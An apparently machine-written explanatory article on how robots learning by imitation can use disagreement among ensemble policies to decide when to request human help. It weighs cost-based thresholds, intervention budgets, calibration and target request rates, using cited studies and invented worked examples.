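# Setting disagreement thresholds against human intervention budgets

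## How disagreement between models becomes a request for help

A disagreement threshold determines when a learning agent, such as a robot, should stop and ask a person for help. The agent runs several models of the same task. In each state, it computes a disagreement score, which measures how far apart the models' outputs are (usually their variance). If the score exceeds the threshold, the agent asks a person to take over for a while or supply the right action.

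The technique belongs to interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a person and keeps collecting corrections while it works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes "robot-gated" requests of this kind from "human-gated" takeovers, where a person watches and decides when to step in. Robot-gated requests free people from watching, but they depend heavily on the threshold. A low threshold makes the robot interrupt constantly, while a high one lets it keep going when it needs help. The choice is hard because the intervention budget limits how much human help the robot can get, whereas with unlimited help one could set the threshold at zero.

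### Five policies and a ring

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a cylinder. A person demonstrated the task 30 times, producing 2,687 pairs of a state and the action the person took in it. The researchers used these pairs to train five neural networks. Each network is a policy that takes in the state (the arm's joint angles and the ring's position) and outputs an action (how far to move and turn the gripper, and whether to open or close it).

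Each of the five networks learned from its own resampled copy of the demonstrations. The resampling draws pairs at random with replacement, so a copy repeats some pairs and omits others. This has little effect where there are many demonstrations, so the networks output similar actions there. But where there are few, each network's output depends on which pairs its copy happened to include, and the actions differ widely.

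The example below shows how the scatter becomes a score. Its numbers are invented and cover only two parts of the action to keep the arithmetic short. It compares a familiar state, where the ring lies much as it did in many demonstrations, with an unfamiliar one, where the ring lies at an angle that hardly any demonstration contains.

| State and movement | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Mean | Variance |
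|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, sideways | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Familiar, downward | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.0008 |
| Unfamiliar, sideways | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1000 |
| Unfamiliar, downward | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.0520 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Hoque and colleagues compute it for each part of the action and then average over the parts, which gives a disagreement score of 0.0005 in the familiar state and 0.076 in the unfamiliar one. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot acts alone in the familiar state and requests help in the unfamiliar one. The mean sideways movement is 0.10 in both, so a robot with only the averaged proposal would have no warning in the unfamiliar state.

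Any threshold between 0.0005 and 0.076 would sort these two states the same way. Choosing one is difficult because many of the other states a robot passes through score in between.

### When the request is right and when it is wrong

A robot can succeed despite a high score or fail despite a low one. It therefore matters how well the threshold separates episodes (attempts at the task) that would have failed without help from those that would have succeeded. Each outcome can occur with a score above or below the threshold, which gives four cases, shown here with invented counts for 100 episodes.

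| | Agent would have failed alone | Agent would have succeeded alone |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Caught failure: 14 | False alarm: 24 |
| No request | Missed failure: 6 | Correct silence: 56 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures preceded by a request, here 14 of 20, or 70 percent. Specificity is the share of successes in which the agent makes no request, here 56 of 80, also 70 percent. The request rate is the share of steps or episodes in which the agent asks for help. This table uses episodes, and the rate is 38 percent. Of the 38 requests, 24 are false alarms, because successes outnumber failures four to one. For a given set of scores, raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, or leaves them unchanged, so no change to the threshold improves both.

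Papers label the four cases differently. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) counts acting, rather than asking, as the "positive" outcome, so its false negative is an unnecessary request and its false positive is an action that fails. A reader who compares error rates across papers can easily get them backwards.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows both kinds of mistake in a driving simulator. In one trajectory, the car in front suddenly turns right. The human expert thinks someone should step in, but the variance of the agent's actions stays below the threshold, so the agent doesn't request help. In the other, a more practised agent is taking a curve correctly, yet the variance exceeds the threshold. The paper uses these trajectories to motivate a rival method, so they show that such mistakes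 happen but not how often.

Five policies can agree and still fail, because they all learned from the same 30 demonstrations and can share a mistake. Hoque and colleagues add a separate estimate of the risk of failure because even a familiar state can leave no room for error, as when the ring is a few millimetres from the cylinder.

False alarms take up an operator's time even when nothing goes wrong. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its identifications of objects. In one ten-minute session, fixed rules raised an alert whenever the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds. In another, a learned policy chose when to alert. The fixed rules produced an average of 17.0 alerts per session, of which 47 percent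 led to an intervention and measurable progress; the learned policy produced 10.7, of which 63 percent did. With the learned alerts, the robot also explored more ground (678 square metres against 596), and people rated their workload lower. The thresholds here applied to the robot's motion, not to disagreement between models, and an alert that brought no progress was not necessarily a false alarm, since the robot may have been stuck beyond the operator's help. On average, even the fixed alerts were better than none, as the session without alerts had the least ground explored and the highest workload.

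The table of four cases is hard to fill in because, once a person takes over, nobody observes whether the agent would have failed. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in simulation by replaying each of 40 robot states twice, once with a person's intervention and once without, under closely matched starting conditions. An easier way is to let the agent run unaided where failure does no harm, and record the scores and outcomes.

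Such records can serve as a calibration set, which is data kept out of training and used to choose the threshold. The models have fitted their training data and tend to agree on it, so disagreement scores from that data are too low to set the threshold from. A designer usually sets the threshold at a quantile of the calibration scores, the value below which a stated share of them lies. If a calibration set holds 1,000 scores, 990 of them lie below the 0.99 quantile, so a threshold there would have produced a request in about 10 of the 1,000 states.

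A high disagreement score can come from epistemic uncertainty, which is caused by too little data, or from aleatoric noise, which is randomness in the task or its labels that more data would not remove. Asking a person is easiest to justify when the uncertainty is epistemic.

### Three budgets under one name

"Limited human help" can refer to at least three measures: the share of steps that get help, the number of requests, or the amount of human time. A method can use little help by one measure and a lot by another.

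In an example from *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), each robot action takes one unit of time, and each switch of control between robot and person takes L units, because the person has to put down other work, reach the controls and understand the situation. A person who takes over 10 times for 2 actions each makes 20 switches and spends 20L + 20 units. One who takes over twice for 10 actions each makes 4 switches and spends 4L + 20. The person performs 20 actions in both cases, so both use the same amount of a budget that counts only human actions. If L is 5, however, the first takes 120 units of human time and the second takes 40.

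The same group's ThriftyDAgger paper puts this into a formula for the burden on the supervisor:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the expected number of requests per episode, I is the expected number of actions the person takes per intervention, and L is the switching delay in time steps. Here L covers both the switch to the person and the switch back, but in the earlier example it covered only one, so confusing the two definitions halves or doubles the calculated delay.

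The ring task shows how much the budgets can differ. Hoque and colleagues compared their own method, which aims for a target rate of requests, with SafeDAgger, an older method in which a classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. The counts in the table are averages per successful training episode, and the shares and times are calculated from them.

| | SafeDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
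|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| Human actions | 19.8 | 43.6 |
| Robot actions | 88.8 | 60.0 |
| Share of steps under human control | 18% | 42% |
| Human time if L = 2 | 27.6 | 45.4 |
| Human time if L = 20 | 97.6 | 61.2 |

ThriftyDAgger makes less than a quarter as many requests for help as SafeDAgger, but it uses human help on more than twice the share of steps. Total human time also depends on the delay, L, and is equal for the two methods when L is about 8 steps. SafeDAgger therefore takes less human time if the operator already has a hand on the controls, while ThriftyDAgger takes less if the operator has to walk across the room.

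"Share of steps" is also ambiguous. It may mean the steps at which the robot asks for help (the request rate) or the steps that the person then controls, and one request can lead to dozens of controlled steps. Researchers also switch between budgets within a single paper. Yuan and colleagues first report the share of each trajectory that the person controlled, counting a plain-language question as one step. Then, to compare how well the robot learns from the corrections, they give every method the same number of intervention trajectories. *VLAConf* (2026), which tests a confidence score for robot policies, sets its budgets at about 10, 20 and 30 percent of episodes, with at most one handover per episode. These are all reasonable choices, but "20 percent" may mean very different things in different papers.

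### EnsembleDAgger and its two fixed numbers

The use of ensemble variance to decide who should act goes back to Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. Their starting point was DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a training loop from 2011. A novice policy and an expert run together, the expert labels the states they reach with the correct action, and the novice trains again on the enlarged data. Someone has to decide at each step whether the novice or the expert acts. EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only if it passes two tests:

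- Doubt: the variance of the ensemble's actions is at most χ.
- Discrepancy: the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action is at most τ.

If either test fails, the expert acts. Both χ and τ are fixed numbers.

The doubt test relies on careful experts avoiding dangerous states. Their demonstrations therefore contain few such states, so a state that looks unfamiliar is more likely to be near danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails in tasks with bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger every time and familiarity does not indicate safety.

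The discrepancy test has a different problem. It measures the distance to the expert's action, so it cannot run until the expert has supplied one. The full rule therefore needs an action from the expert at every step, either to carry out when the variance is high or to use for comparison when it is low. This did no harm in the original experiments, where the expert was a computer program and the aim was safe training. Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce queries within an episode. With a busy person as the expert, the rule would use up the help it is supposed to ration.

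There are two ways to avoid needing the expert's action at every step. One is to predict the discrepancy, as SafeDAgger does with a classifier that is trained on states where the expert's action is recorded and afterwards needs only the current state. The other is to drop the discrepancy test, by setting τ to infinity, and rely on doubt alone. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an ensemble of five networks. For the same loss in the combined performance of novice and expert, the doubt test alone trained better novices than the discrepancy test alone. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, the doubt test confined the novice to states near the training data, while the discrepancy test also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action matched the expert's by chance, which may explain the difference.

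The discrepancy test can also be used to decide when to end an intervention, because the person in control is already providing actions to compare with the policy's. LazyDAgger hands control back only when the true discrepancy falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

In the pendulum experiment, the researchers searched for a new value of χ before every episode so that the novice could act in a set fraction of all possible states, which is already a kind of budget. They considered this search impractical for larger problems, where they fixed the thresholds in advance, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that they offer no method for choosing them. EnsembleDAgger has still remained a standard baseline. In the 2026 experiments of Yuan and colleagues, it put the person in control for 16 to 27 percent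 of each trajectory, compared with 5 to 6 percent for their own method, though any such figure for EnsembleDAgger depends on where the experimenters set the threshold.

### One task, three thresholds

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) shows in an appendix how much depends on the disagreement threshold. A simulated robot learns to carry a cup to where an expert wants it. It starts with 10 demonstrations and retrains after each of 15 rounds of deployment. At round 5 the expert changes the goal, and the robot should detect that its learned behavior no longer fits. The simulated expert also has a 20 percent chance of intervening unasked at each step. EnsembleDAgger used three networks, and a learned safety classifier replaced the discrepancy test.

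With the threshold at 0.03, the robot detected the change in the expert and learned the new goal quickly, but it asked for help 70 to 80 percent of the time from the first round, before anything had changed. With the threshold tripled to 0.09, EnsembleDAgger missed the change and kept predicting the wrong actions.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.06 because at that value the robot asked some questions, but not too many, in the rounds before the change. They were tuning it by eye to an unstated budget. Even at this threshold, EnsembleDAgger reacted weakly when the goal moved, and the expert's share of the steps stayed close to 30 percent. Under their own method, which adjusts its uncertainty as the expert's answers come in, that share rose from about 20 to about 60 percent. The sweep covers one simple task with three random seeds, so the exact values matter less than how narrow the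 usable range is.

A threshold that works in one setting also may not work in another. Variance is measured in the squared units of the action, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every score by 10,000. Zhao and colleagues used an EnsembleDAgger threshold of 0.005 on a real robot arm that wiped a whiteboard, a twelfth of their value in simulation. On the arm, they also used three samples from a single policy instead of three networks. Scores also shift as the robot retrains, so a threshold that suited it early in training may not suit it later. Cai and colleagues report that a variance-based baseline kept triggering requests for help in places where the agent had already become competent.

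Researchers have proposed four rules to replace tuning by eye, and they differ in what the designer has to know beforehand:

- Put a price on a missed failure and a price on a request, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total cost.
- Decide how often people can afford to answer, and set the threshold at the quantile of past scores that would have produced that request rate.
- Collect failures that have already happened, and set the threshold low enough that a chosen share of them, say 95 percent, would have triggered a request.
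- State the error rate that is tolerable, and use a calibration set to find a threshold for which a theorem keeps the rate below that limit, as long as new data behave like the calibration data.

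## Setting the threshold by the costs of missed failures and requests

Suppose a robot arm has a 12 percent chance of dropping a glass if it works alone and a 2 percent chance if a person guides it. Asking for help lowers that chance by 10 percentage points. If a broken glass is as bad as 30 requests, asking once prevents as much harm on average as 3 requests cause, so the robot should ask. If a broken glass is only as bad as 5 requests, asking prevents half as much harm as it causes, so the robot should carry on alone.

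To put this generally, let p be the probability that the robot fails alone, q the probability that it fails with help, F the cost of a failure and R the cost of a request. Acting alone costs pF on average, and asking costs R + qF. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(p − q) × F > R

If help always works, q is zero and the robot should ask whenever p exceeds R/F. If one failure is as bad as 25 requests, the robot should ask whenever the chance of failure is above 4 percent.

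This rule weighs missed failures against requests, which is the tradeoff a threshold has to make. Given correct probabilities and costs, no other rule has a lower expected total cost, at least when one request doesn't affect the next. A target request rate may be far too high or too low for the task, and there is no way to tell which from the target alone. With costs, it is also clear how to adjust the threshold, since the robot should ask less if the operator gets busier, which raises R, and more if the cargo is fragile, which raises F.

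In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) applied this principle to a robot as an alternative to hand-tuned uncertainty thresholds. They measured both costs in human time, assigning 1 unit to a demonstration and, in most experiments, 5 to recovering the robot after a failure. Before each episode, the robot estimated its chance of success from its results in similar situations, then chose the option with the lower expected cost. In 1,200 episodes of a simulated block-pushing task, raising the failure cost from 3 to 5 to 7 increased the number of demonstrations from 281 to 332 to 421, without anyone retuning a threshold.

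They also had a wheeled robot drive through a partly closed door 400 times. It requested 142 demonstrations, and the total cost was 442. Giving a robot the same number of demonstrations at the start cost 517, which works out to 75 failures instead of 60. Each method was run only once. In a simpler simulated navigation task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start cost slightly less (349) than the best version of the cost rule (358). A demonstration also trains the robot for later episodes, and a rule based only on the current episode's costs omits that benefit.

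### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The rule p > R/F is much older than learning robots. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) restate Chow's model in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, with one cost for a wrong label and another for a rejection. The best strategy is to reject whenever the expected cost of the best available label exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

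Chow's model gives every rejection the same penalty and doesn't include the person who handles the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, added that person and called the result "learning to defer". In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, and the doctor it works with is even worse. A model with Chow's reject option would hand these cases over because it is unsure, even though it would do better to keep them. Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input.

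*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The paper also allows for a charge per query, which gives the rule with p, q, F and R above.

The difference p − q matters for robots too, because operators can't fix every problem. Jiang and colleagues trained their alert policy to predict both the progress the robot would make alone and the progress it would likely make after an intervention. A simpler policy they compared it with raised an alert only if predicted progress was below 0.2 without an intervention and above 0.2 with one.

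Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out the effect of imperfect help in numbers. After a failed attempt, a simulated robot can either choose a repair from its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A wrong repair costs as much as 10 retries and a question as much as 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives a useless answer 15 percent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 percent of the time. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is wrong with probability p, the chance of a wrong repair after asking is 0.15p + 0.05, so asking pays when

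(0.85p − 0.05) × 10 > 3

This holds when p is above 0.41, meaning the robot's confidence is below about 59 percent. The threshold would be 0.30 with a perfect answerer, so unreliable help makes the robot ask less often. If a question costs 6, the robot should ask only when p is above 0.76, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Most recent work on learning to defer concerns how to train such a rule from examples. The total cost is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model either flips a decision or changes nothing. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. They try to prove that the surrogate is "Bayes-consistent", meaning that minimising it leads to the rule with the lowest total cost, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Mozannar and Sontag gave a Bayes-consistent surrogate for problems with many classes.

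But real models have limited flexibility. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that training with earlier consistent surrogate losses could fail to find a simple classifier and deferral rule that together made no errors. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), losses designed for several experts had the same weakness. Surrogate losses from 2025 avoid this weakness and are still Bayes-consistent, with one expert or several.

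Two papers include the cost of requests in training. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), each expert has a known fee, which the method adds to the cost of that expert's errors, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest expected total. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) separately estimates how often the model and each expert are right, then compares the estimates. Both papers include consistency proofs showing that training can find the lowest-cost rule for given costs, but someone still has to supply those costs. Training also needs examples of what the experts would have done, which takes human time before the robot makes its first request. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this problem.

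### Turning disagreement into a probability of failure

The cost rule requires a probability, but a disagreement score is a variance, so multiplying a score of 0.01 by the cost of a broken glass gives a meaningless number.

Franc and colleagues show that a score only has to rank inputs from least to most risky if the designer tunes the threshold to reach a target, such as a share of inputs to accept. The cost rule sets the threshold equal to the cost ratio, so the score's values must be right as well as their order. Papers can obscure this difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports "calibration" for ensembles of robot policies, but measures it by how well uncertainty correlates with success rates across tasks. The rank correlation could be perfect whether failure rates ran from 1 to 5 percent or from 50 to 90 percent, but the cost rule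 would give very different answers for those two ranges.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) uses a stricter definition of calibration, under which a robot is calibrated if it succeeds in 80 percent of the trials in which it reports 80 percent confidence. To turn a disagreement score into this kind of confidence, the designer fits a curve to the scores and outcomes in a calibration set of unaided episodes. The models produce a score at every step, but each episode has only one outcome, so the designer must choose one score per episode, such as the first or the highest.

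A common choice of curve is Platt scaling, an S-shaped function with two adjustable numbers, which the designer sets so that the recorded outcomes are as likely as possible. Here is an invented example that uses the logarithm of the score s:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 + 2 log₁₀ s))

The failure probability is 2 percent at a score of 0.001, 12 percent at 0.01 and 50 percent at 0.1. If help always works and a failure is as bad as 10 requests, the robot should ask for help when the failure probability is above 10 percent, which puts the threshold at a score of 0.008. If a failure is as bad as 25 requests, the threshold falls to 0.0026.

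Isotonic regression is an alternative that assumes only that the failure probability never falls as the score rises. It can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) warns that it overfits small calibration sets. In *When to Act* (2026), a study of assistive robots that predict a person's intentions, isotonic regression cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy tenfold, to 0.039, without changing the accuracy of the predictions.

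The designer then has to check the curve on episodes that weren't used to fit it. The usual method is to sort these episodes by predicted probability, divide them into groups and compare each group's average prediction with its failure rate. If the average prediction in a group of 50 is 8 percent and 6 of the 50 fail, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap over all groups is the expected calibration error. A curve with no calibration error can still be useless for deciding when to ask, for example if 5 percent of episodes fail and the curve assigns 5 percent to every score. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), also reflects how well the curve distinguishes failures from successes. For the cost rule, accuracy matters most near R/F, where a small error can change the decision.

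One curve may not suit every stage of a task. Zollo and Zemel tested robot policies in simulation, measuring a model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen action. Calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. They point out that a policy can have high confidence in its next movement even after a failure it can't undo. Disagreement could also be low after such a failure, since five policies may all predict the same motion for lifting a gripper that has already dropped its object.

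The curve is sometimes flat. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, which choose a diagnosis from images and text. They measured how much the models could save by asking only when they were wrong, compared with the better of always asking and never asking. Using disagreement between repeated runs of a model to decide when to ask achieved none of that saving. The test sets were small, with 35 or 36 episodes per type of failure, and these models were mostly guessing. Still, fitting a curve would expose a useless score before deployment, whereas a threshold tuned to a request rate would keep producing requests at that rate.

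A system can also learn the curve during deployment. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer each question several times and use the number of matching answers as the score. Experts' reviews then show how often the model is right at each level of agreement. But the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If a few lucky early reviews make a level look safe, the system stops requesting reviews at that level and never discovers the mistake. The method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Rigter and colleagues instead use optimistic estimates, because their robot can find out whether it succeeds alone only by trying.

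### Two thresholds over 1,000 episodes

Suppose a robot working alone would fail in 50 of 1,000 episodes, and requesting human help always prevents the failure. The designer is choosing between a higher threshold, A, and a lower one, B.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught failures | 40 | 48 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
| Total requests | 135 | 333 |
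| Sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Share of requests that avert a failure | 30% | 14% |

B makes 198 more requests than A and prevents 8 more failures, or 24.75 extra requests per additional failure prevented. B is therefore better only if a failure costs more than 24.75 requests. The next table gives the total cost, in requests, at different failure costs, including for never asking and always asking.

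| Cost of one failure | Never ask | Threshold A | Threshold B | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 requests | **150** | 165 | 339 | 1,000 |
| 10 requests | 500 | **235** | 353 | 1,000 |
| 50 requests | 2,500 | 635 | **433** | 1,000 |
| 500 requests | 25,000 | 5,135 | 1,333 | **1,000** |

The choice between A and B depends on the 198 requests that B adds, not on the average share of useful requests, which is 30 percent under A and 14 percent under B. Only 8 of the added requests, or 4 percent, avert a failure. Episodes with scores between the two thresholds therefore have a 4 percent chance of failure, so by the rule p > R/F, asking in them is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about 25 requests.

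The averages do show whether a threshold is better than never asking. Doctors face the same question when they use a test to decide whom to treat, and they answer it with net benefit, the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains net benefit through the share of alarms that are true. For A that share is 30 percent, so its requests are worthwhile overall if R/F is lower than that, which means a failure must be more than about 3.4 times as bad as a request. For B, a failure must be more than about 6.9 times as bad.

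The share of requests that are useful falls quickly when failures are rare. The table below keeps each threshold's sensitivity and specificity fixed and varies only how often the robot would fail.

| Failures per 1,000 episodes | Useful requests, A | Useful requests, B | Failure cost above which B beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 44% | 6 requests |
| 50 | 30% | 14% | 24.75 requests |
| 5 | 4% | 2% | about 250 requests |

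When the robot improves from 50 failures to 5, 96 percent of A's requests are therefore false alarms, which makes the robot more annoying to supervise. The designer should normally raise the threshold as the robot improves, unless the remaining failures are much more serious. These figures also depend on knowing the sensitivities, which a designer would have to estimate from only a few dozen failures.

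### A budget of 200 requests

Now suppose the operators can answer only 200 requests per 1,000 episodes. B needs 333, so they can't use it, however expensive failures are. A needs 135, which leaves 65 unused.

The best use of a limited budget follows from the same cost comparison. Write vᵢ for the expected saving from asking in episode i, which is (p − q) × F for that episode, and let xᵢ be 1 if the robot asks and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to choose the xᵢ so that

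Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − R) is as large as possible, while Σ xᵢ ≤ 200

The standard method is to replace the limit with an extra charge, λ, on every request. This charge is the Lagrange multiplier. The quantity to maximise becomes

Σ xᵢ(vᵢ − R − λ) + 200λ

Each episode now appears in its own term, so the robot can decide on each one separately and should ask when vᵢ > R + λ. The designer starts with λ at zero and, if the robot would make more than 200 requests, raises it until the robot makes 200. Otherwise, λ stays at zero and the budget has no effect.

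Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that a rule of this form is optimal when a person can handle at most a fixed share of cases and requests carry no penalty up to that limit. The best policy ranks cases by the model's expected loss minus the person's, and hands the top share to the person. Nobody can observe that difference for a new case, so they train a second model to predict which cases belong in the top share.

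The multiplier λ is the net saving if the operators could answer 201 requests instead of 200. In the example, the designer could use the 65 spare requests by applying threshold B in a randomly chosen third of the episodes and A in the rest, which would catch about 42.6 failures. A threshold between A and B would do at least as well if the chance of failure rises with the score. Each extra request averts about 0.04 failures. If a failure costs as much as 100 requests, the extra request saves the cost of 4.04 requests and costs 1, so λ is about 3. More operator time would therefore be worth up to four times its normal cost.

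If some requests take longer than others, the charge for each request should depend on how long it takes. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) covers the general case, in which each choice has its own value and cost. The rule subtracts λ times the cost from the value. A two-minute request that prevents 0.04 failures then has priority over a ten-minute request that prevents 0.10, because it prevents twice as many per minute.

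The penalty for a request can also change from one moment to the next. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, questions wait in a queue for an expert, and each new one can delay later ones. The penalty for deferring therefore includes this expected delay. When the queue is full, the system can't defer at all. In simulations with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the expert cleared each question before the next arrived, but mattered a great deal when the expert was slower. People can also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled, which in the rule above means q depends on earlier requests.

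### When nobody knows what a failure costs

The main objection to the cost rule is that F is often unknown or disputed. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may be measured in different physical units. A robot's failures might include a scratched table, a lost hour and an injured bystander, while its requests take minutes of attention. The person who pays for the operators may also not be the person who gets hurt. Pathak and Krishna stipulated their costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends capping the abstention rate when nobody can put a precise cost on abstaining and the bottleneck is how fast people can process the inputs. Chow had already solved both the capped-rate and fixed-cost versions in 1957.

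Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. Medical statisticians rely on this. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains that the costs determine the best threshold, so we can infer something about the costs from a chosen threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the example of treating patients whose risk is above 10 percent, which means accepting nine false positives for each true positive. If a robot's requests always avert the failure, having it ask for help when the risk of failure is above 10 percent means counting one failure as being as bad as ten requests. A designer who picks A over B with no budget in force is counting a failure as less bad than 24.75 requests, and might change the threshold after learning this.

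This reply is sound, but it doesn't make the costs any easier to find. Inferring a cost ratio from a threshold requires a calibrated curve, which someone tuning a variance threshold by eye doesn't have. Under a budget, the implied ratio may reflect only how many operators are on duty. A team that uses A because it can't answer 333 requests might consider a failure 30 times as bad as a request, or 3,000 times.

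A rough estimate of the cost of a failure is often enough. Among the four options in the example, A has the lowest total cost if a failure costs between about 3.4 and 24.75 requests, and B does from there up to about 333. Two people who estimate the cost of a failure at 5 and 20 requests should therefore choose the same threshold. If their estimates are 20 and 30, they need to resolve the difference or look for a threshold between A and B. A single F is harder to defend when failures differ greatly in severity. The robot should then ask at a lower probability of failure near a bystander than near an empty table, and a single threshold on the disagreement score can't do that.

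## Setting the threshold to meet a target rate of requests

The target-rate rule starts from the number of people on shift, which a team can usually count even when it can't agree on how bad a failure would be. The designer decides what share of steps may produce a request, then sets the threshold so that the same share of the robot's past scores lies above it.

The target could be derived from staffing levels, as in remote assistance for driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time to answer requests from a fleet of 3,000 cars. That gives each car an average of 1.4 minutes of an agent's attention per hour. If an answer takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), the agents can handle at most 2.8 requests per car per hour. A car that computes its score once a second takes 3,600 steps an hour, so the target could be no higher than 0.08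 percent of steps. This calculation doesn't require putting a monetary value on a collision. Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often remote staff actually intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey.

The rule also needs less data than the cost rule. It uses only the scores from states the robot has already visited, while the cost rule needs a record of whether unaided episodes succeeded or failed. This helps when the robot is new or when letting it fail would be dangerous.

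A third advantage is that changing the units of the scores doesn't change the states in which the robot asks for help, because the quantile rescales with the scores. Fixed thresholds don't carry over like this. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, used EnsembleDAgger thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on three simulated tasks. *TubeDAgger* (2025) compares several methods, each at the best settings from a sweep. A sweep takes only computing time in simulation, but with a real operator, every threshold tried uses up some of the help the threshold is meant to save.

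### Computing a threshold from past scores

Suppose a robot has visited 20 states and may ask for help in 10 percent of them. Here are its disagreement scores, invented and sorted:

0.0004, 0.0005, 0.0007, 0.0008, 0.0009, 0.0011, 0.0012, 0.0014, 0.0016, 0.0019, 0.0022, 0.0026, 0.0031, 0.0038, 0.0047, 0.0060, 0.0085, 0.0120, 0.0310, 0.0760

Ten percent of 20 is 2, so the threshold should be the 18th score, 0.0120, which leaves two scores above it. Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores and gives 0.0139 instead, but the same two states lie above it. The threshold would be 0.0310 for a 5 percent target and 0.0060 for a 20 percent target.

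If the target rate is α, the threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the past scores. A 1 percent target therefore requires at least 100 scores for even one to lie above the threshold, and many more in practice. With 300, only the top three lie above it, and all three may come from consecutive steps of one bad episode.

### How ThriftyDAgger asks for help and hands back control

Hoque and colleagues built this rule into ThriftyDAgger, the method they tested on the ring task. The user specifies a target share of steps on which the robot should request help, and the method sets its own thresholds. In every state, it computes a novelty score, which is the variance across the five policies, and a risk score, which estimates the chance that the robot will fail to finish the task from that state.

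The risk estimate comes from a separate network, Q, which takes in a state and an action and outputs the estimated chance of reaching the goal. Risk is 1 − Q. The network learns from recorded steps. In a goal state, its training target is 1. In any other state, the target is

0.9999 × Q(next state, robot's action there)

Credit for success therefore spreads backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it. Q should be close to 1 at a state from which the robot always succeeds, and close to 0.5 where it succeeds half the time. The factor of 0.9999 makes Q slightly higher when success comes sooner, but the effect is small because an episode of the ring task lasts at most 175 steps, and 0.9999 to the power of 175 is 0.98.

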